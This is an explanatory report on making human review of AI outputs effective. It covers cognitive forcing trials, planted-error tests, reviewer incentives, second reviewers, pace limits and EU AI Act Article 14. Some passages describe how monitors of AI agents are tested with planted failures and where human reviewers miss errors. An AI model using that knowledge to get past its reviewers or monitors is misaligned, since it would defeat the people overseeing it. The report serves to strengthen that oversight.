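Writing good criteria takes expertise, and language models cannot yet reliably replace experts. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models asked to write rubrics without examples tended to produce generic, vague criteria. AI judges were better at telling good answers from bad ones when they used rubrics people had written for each question than when they used general rubrics. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), agreement between human and AI graders fell by 15–20% when a model expanded expert-written criteria, probably because the extra wording changed the criteria's emphasis.

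Reviewers can judge every criterion correctly and still approve a bad output if the criteria leave out the question the review is meant to answer. This happened when a model split the task of detecting deception into parts.

### Ticking a box by appearance

Reviewers can also replace a smaller question with an easier one. They may tick "cites a reliable source" because the answer names a journal, or "explains the side effects" because it mentions nausea. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research on the "halo effect", in which a rater's overall impression influences their scores on individual criteria.

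The clearest evidence comes from a study by Hosking and colleagues, in which crowdworkers were asked to mark specific kinds of error but missed most of the factual errors in answers that sounded authoritative. Asking them whether an answer contained a factual error was not enough to make them check the facts.

This is a good reason to have reviewers record the evidence as well as the verdict. A reviewer who must copy the sentence that gives the dosing interval has to open a source. They could still copy a sentence about the wrong disease, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people may misjudge even a prescribed check. But a colleague can later read the copied sentence and see the mistake.

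## Making reviewers commit, give reasons and face tests

An organisation can also keep the same question and change how reviewers answer it. The clinic could hide the chatbot's answer until the reviewer has written down how often patients take methotrexate, or occasionally insert a wrong dose to see which reviewers notice. These designs all take time or money, and a reviewer can comply with most of them without checking the dose.

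### Answering before the AI does

Cognitive forcing is an interface rule that makes people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with 199 online workers. For each pictured meal, the workers chose the ingredient to remove to cut the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them. On a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested removing one that contained little.

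Some workers had no AI, and others saw the AI's suggestion at once. In the forcing designs, workers had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it. The table shows how the workers did on the first choice, which ingredient to remove.

| Design | Correct on all meals | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
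|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers on the meals the AI got wrong, but people who never saw the AI did far better on those meals. Accuracy across all meals hardly changed, so accuracy on the meals the AI got right must have fallen by about five points. Forcing probably led workers to reject some good advice too. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

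Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The average ratings only partly support this. Workers found the forcing designs more complex, but they liked and trusted them only slightly less, and those differences could be due to chance. The stronger evidence is that workers who liked or trusted the system more did worse on the meals it got wrong. That correlation may reflect differences between trusting and sceptical people as much as between designs. Still, a company choosing its interface by user ratings would have some reason to pick the one that showed the suggestion at once.

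*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, in which three forcing designs also failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. It also cites five studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. Forcing may have a similar limit, since a 30-second pause gives reviewers time to check but doesn't make checking easier.

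### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested forcing on people with medical training in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. The 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers call the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Half saw the AI's verdict before hearing each recording. The other half listened and gave their own answer first, then saw the verdict and could change their answer.

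The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. In fact, they had set its verdicts by hand so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten.

Participants' final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, those who answered before seeing the AI's verdict got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the verdict first. The groups' scores changed differently over the four blocks (*p* = .037), but individual scores varied widely and each group had only 24 people. The gap in the last block has a standard error of about 7 points, so that gap alone could be due to chance. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that making people answer first didn't help than that it reduced their accuracy.

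Forcing reviewers to answer first cannot give them a skill they lack. Someone who can't recognise a heart murmur will just guess. But lack of skill does not explain the decline here, because the forcing group's first answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first. Their accuracy dropped after they saw the AI's verdict. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so it disagreed with participants only when their first answer was correct. Anyone who switched to the AI's answer was therefore giving up a correct one.

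They lacked evidence about who was wrong, because nobody told them the right answers and the only figure they had for the AI's accuracy was 96%. Their confidence in their first answers fell before their trust in the AI did, even though those answers had not become worse. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked whether the system had changed. A conscientious reviewer who repeatedly disagrees with an AI may conclude that they are the one making mistakes.

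In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as an extra sign that the system had failed. Participants saw the same mismatched display when they gave their first answers, so the mismatch can't easily explain why they then changed those answers. Few real systems would drop from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and a subtler decline might be even harder to notice.

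Asking for a first answer might be more useful if the reviewer didn't also have to settle disagreements with the AI. The hospital could send every case on which they differ to someone else. In the last block, this would have kept reviewers from changing their correct first answers. It would not have caught the cases where both the reviewer and the AI were wrong, and Schlicker and colleagues did not test it.

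### Planted errors

A planted error is a known mistake placed among real items to see whether reviewers catch it. Reviewers can then be told when they have missed something, which is the evidence that was missing in the heart-sound trial. Planting errors also makes them less rare, which should weaken the prevalence effect. Finding an error can also make people pay attention. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that finding an AI had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

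Airports have the longest experience with this method. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software put it there. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score too low, and some airports tie rewards or penalties to the scores.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, provides the best evidence that the scores are valid. They analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The scores predicted how screeners did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Few other measures of reviewers' attention have passed a comparable check against the real task.

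A screener can sometimes spot a planted item without searching the bag properly. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 X-ray images with planted threats. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners might start looking for fakes instead of threats. Scores based only on planted threats also don't count false alarms, so screeners can raise their scores by reporting threats more often.

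Planted errors in text have the same weakness. A random word in a translation tests whether someone is reading, as do the attention checks common in crowd work. The crowdworkers who missed factual errors in confident answers had passed such checks. A planted error has to be both false and fluent to test whether reviewers judge truth by fluency. The clinic's best source of such errors would be its chatbot's past mistakes, with their fluent wording unchanged.

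AI companies have used this method on software more than on their own reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, where they work, tested the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in records of AI agents' actions. They found no public test of the people who review what those monitors flag. Anthropic did plant dangerous commands, but to test people hired to use its coding agent. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues propose that companies report how many planted flaws get past both the monitors and the reviewers. They also suggest planting flaws in AI agents' proposals for major decisions, such as whether to release a model, and counting how often senior staff overrule those proposals.

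Pistillo and colleagues add that such tests probably overstate how well reviewers do in ordinary work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss a planted error should be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may use the data for other purposes.

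### The number of planted errors needed

Suppose the clinic wants to know whether a reviewer catches 50% or 80% of wrong doses. It plants 25 wrong doses and passes anyone who catches at least 17. By chance, a reviewer who typically catches 50% would pass about 5% of the time, and one who typically catches 80% would fail about 5% of the time. With ten planted errors and a pass mark of seven, those risks rise to 17% and 12%.

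If the reviewer judges 100 answers a day at four minutes each, the clinic can spread the 25 errors over two working weeks. They make up 2.5% of the answers and take ten minutes of the reviewer's day. Writing them takes about four hours at ten minutes each, though the clinic can reuse the set as long as reviewers don't discuss it with each other. The clinic also needs a reliable way to stop a planted dose from reaching a patient if the reviewer approves it.

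This test can distinguish a poor reviewer from a good one but cannot measure a catch rate precisely. A reviewer who catches 17 of the 25 planted errors scores 68%, but their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 85%. To have a good chance of detecting that a new procedure raised the catch rate from 50% to 80%, the clinic would need about 39 planted errors before the change and 39 after it.

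Ranking staff takes more planted images, because most of their scores differ by less than 30 points. Buser and colleagues found that a screener's score became minimally reliable after about 100 planted images, with about 70% of the variation in scores reflecting real differences between screeners. They recommend at least 80%, and ideally more than 90%, when a score has consequences for the screener. By the formula they use, reaching 80% would take about 170 images, and reaching 90% would take about 390.

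All this takes longer when reviewers have few records to check. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff review about 50 records of agents' activity a week. If one in every 20 contained a planted flaw, the company would need ten weeks to collect 25 results, and those would measure the team's overall performance rather than any one reviewer's.

### Paying for accuracy

Paying reviewers should help most when they could check a claim but don't think it's worth the effort. In Sirota and colleagues' experiment with trick problems, a bonus barely increased the share of errors that people corrected. People who feel sure of an answer have little reason to recheck it, even for a bonus.

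A badly designed bonus can reward reviewers for approving answers without checking them. Suppose 10% of the chatbot's answers are wrong and the clinic pays 50 pence for every correct verdict. A reviewer who approves everything unread earns an average of 45 pence an answer, while one who checks perfectly earns 50. If checking an answer takes four minutes, the reviewer earns an extra 5 pence for that time, or 75 pence an hour.

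The clinic could instead pay £5 for each wrong answer caught and deduct £1 for each right answer rejected. A perfect checker would still average 50 pence an answer, approving everything would earn nothing, and rejecting everything would lose 40 pence an answer. But the clinic can pay this way only for answers with gold labels. If most of those are planted errors, reviewers will profit from learning what planted errors look like.

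Changing existing incentives may be cheaper than adding a bonus. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping targets for the number of items processed and not letting people approve outputs when they benefit from the approval.

### Written reasons

A reviewer who has to give a reason must say something about the claim, and a colleague can later judge whether the reason is sound. Mitchell and colleagues propose asking questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" when the stakes are high. None of the experiments described here tested written reasons on their own.

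There is better evidence of how requiring reasons can backfire. When Sirota and colleagues made it more laborious to change an answer, people corrected fewer of their errors. A form that demands a reason only for rejections could discourage rejections in the same way. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, which applies EU law to an AI system for prostate scans, recommends that users who find the AI's output inconsistent with the scan send the case to a radiologist and document why. Documenting the reason makes sense as a record, but the procedure makes disagreeing with the AI more work than agreeing. A hospital could reduce this difference by also asking for reasons on a random sample of approvals.

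Writing reasons for 100 answers a day, at one minute each, would take an hour and 40 minutes. Reviewers could save time by pasting "dose checked and appropriate" into every form, or by asking a chatbot to write something more convincing. Fluent writing would then mislead whoever audits the reasons, as it does the reviewers who check the answers.

A request for evidence is harder to satisfy in this way. The clinic's form could ask for the dosing interval printed in the drug reference and the page it appears on. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, participants who produced evidence of a hidden defect usually recognised what it meant. However, participants chose what to test, so the more skilled programmers may account for much of this result. Requiring evidence from everyone might work less well.

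### A second reviewer

A second review helps because two people may miss different errors. If each misses 40% of the wrong doses and their misses are independent, both will miss only 16%. But suppose 30% of the wrong doses come with a genuine citation about cancer patients that every reviewer accepts, and each reviewer misses one in seven of the rest. Each still misses 40% overall, but together they miss 31%, so the clinic has doubled its reviewing costs to raise the catch rate from 60% to 69%.

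In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, a majority vote was between five and six points more accurate than individuals working alone. That gain is useful but much smaller than fully independent judgments would produce.

The second reviewer should not see the first verdict, because it could anchor their own, as a colleague's mark did for the Greek teachers. It is also easy to add a second signature below the first without looking. Each reviewer can assume that the other has checked, so the file may show two approvals when neither has.

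To save money, the clinic could send only some answers to a second person. It would do best to include a random sample of approved answers, because sending only the answers the first reviewer doubted would miss the errors that reviewer didn't notice.

### Limits on pace

Limits on working time or speed are meant to prevent fatigue and leave enough time for each item. The EU allows airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes before they take a break or change tasks. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) tested whether that limit is needed. In a one-hour laboratory task, screeners who took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes did no better than those who worked straight through.

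Buser also followed screeners at a European airport for four months, in sessions of up to an hour. Their hit rate fell over a session only when they were inspecting many images per minute. An earlier field study, described in a newsletter by CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, found that the hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. Speed therefore seems to matter more than time on the job, which supports limiting items per hour rather than requiring breaks. Buser suggests that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes.

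Neither study randomly assigned limits on screeners' pace, so busy periods may have differed from quieter ones in other ways. Buser concludes that longer sessions mainly made screeners less inclined to report a threat and changed their ability to recognise one only a little. Feedback from planted threats might correct that reluctance without slowing screeners down.

If a clinic limits each reviewer to 15 answers an hour instead of 30, it needs twice as many reviewers or its queue will grow. Pistillo and colleagues give an extreme example in which an incident produces 5,000 alerts and a team can review 50 a week, so reviewing them all would take nearly two years. They note that people could probably work faster in an emergency.

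A limit also can't ensure that reviewers spend the extra time checking. If the software requires four minutes per answer, a reviewer can glance at the answer and read the news until the button becomes active. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that this is one of a set of requirements that fall mainly on providers, the companies that develop such systems or put them on the market. The provider must build in suitable controls or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation using the system.

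Under the Act, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The extent of each requirement depends on the risk and the setting. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

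When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. It does not set a number of reviewers for other systems.

These duties have not started. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) gives the same December date for when deployers' checks start. Regulators have therefore not had to decide what evidence of oversight they will accept.

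The Act requires people to be able to oversee a system but sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. A short course on automation bias might meet its awareness requirement, but awareness alone does little to prevent the bias. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had trained in evaluating AI output, and faulty advice still misled some of them. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, recommends set procedures for overriding the AI's output and dashboards that explain it. Override procedures are clearly useful, but explanations are a weaker safeguard because people have often followed wrong advice that came with one.

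The table sets out what an organisation could infer from the records that each design leaves.

| Record | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|
| Name, time and approval | A person was present and clicked |
| Certificate in automation bias | The person has heard of the problem |
| Items per hour | There was, or was not, enough time to check |
| First answer, stored before the AI's verdict | The person formed a view, and kept it or gave it up |
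| Quoted source with page number | Someone found the relevant passage, which an auditor can read |
| Two verdicts given separately | How often reviewers disagree, though not who is right |
| Results on planted errors, with wrong rejections of sound outputs | How often reviewers catch errors of that kind |

The first two rows show little more than that a reviewer was present. A record of items per hour can prove that oversight failed, as when reviewers spend 1.2 seconds per insurance claim, but it can't prove that oversight worked. First answers, quoted sources and separate verdicts are better evidence because someone can examine them afterwards. Only planted errors, or an audit of real outputs against gold labels, measure whether reviewers notice when the system is wrong. A company's strongest evidence would be such a test, together with proof that reviewers have the authority to act on what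 they find.

The reviewer's authority to stop an output needs separate evidence. A UK parliamentary committee concluded in September 2026 that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough, and that a reviewer must be informed and independent enough to reach their own view. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), written by a UK government scientific adviser in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. An organisation can also test this by planting an error and recording whether the output was stopped after the reviewer rejected it.
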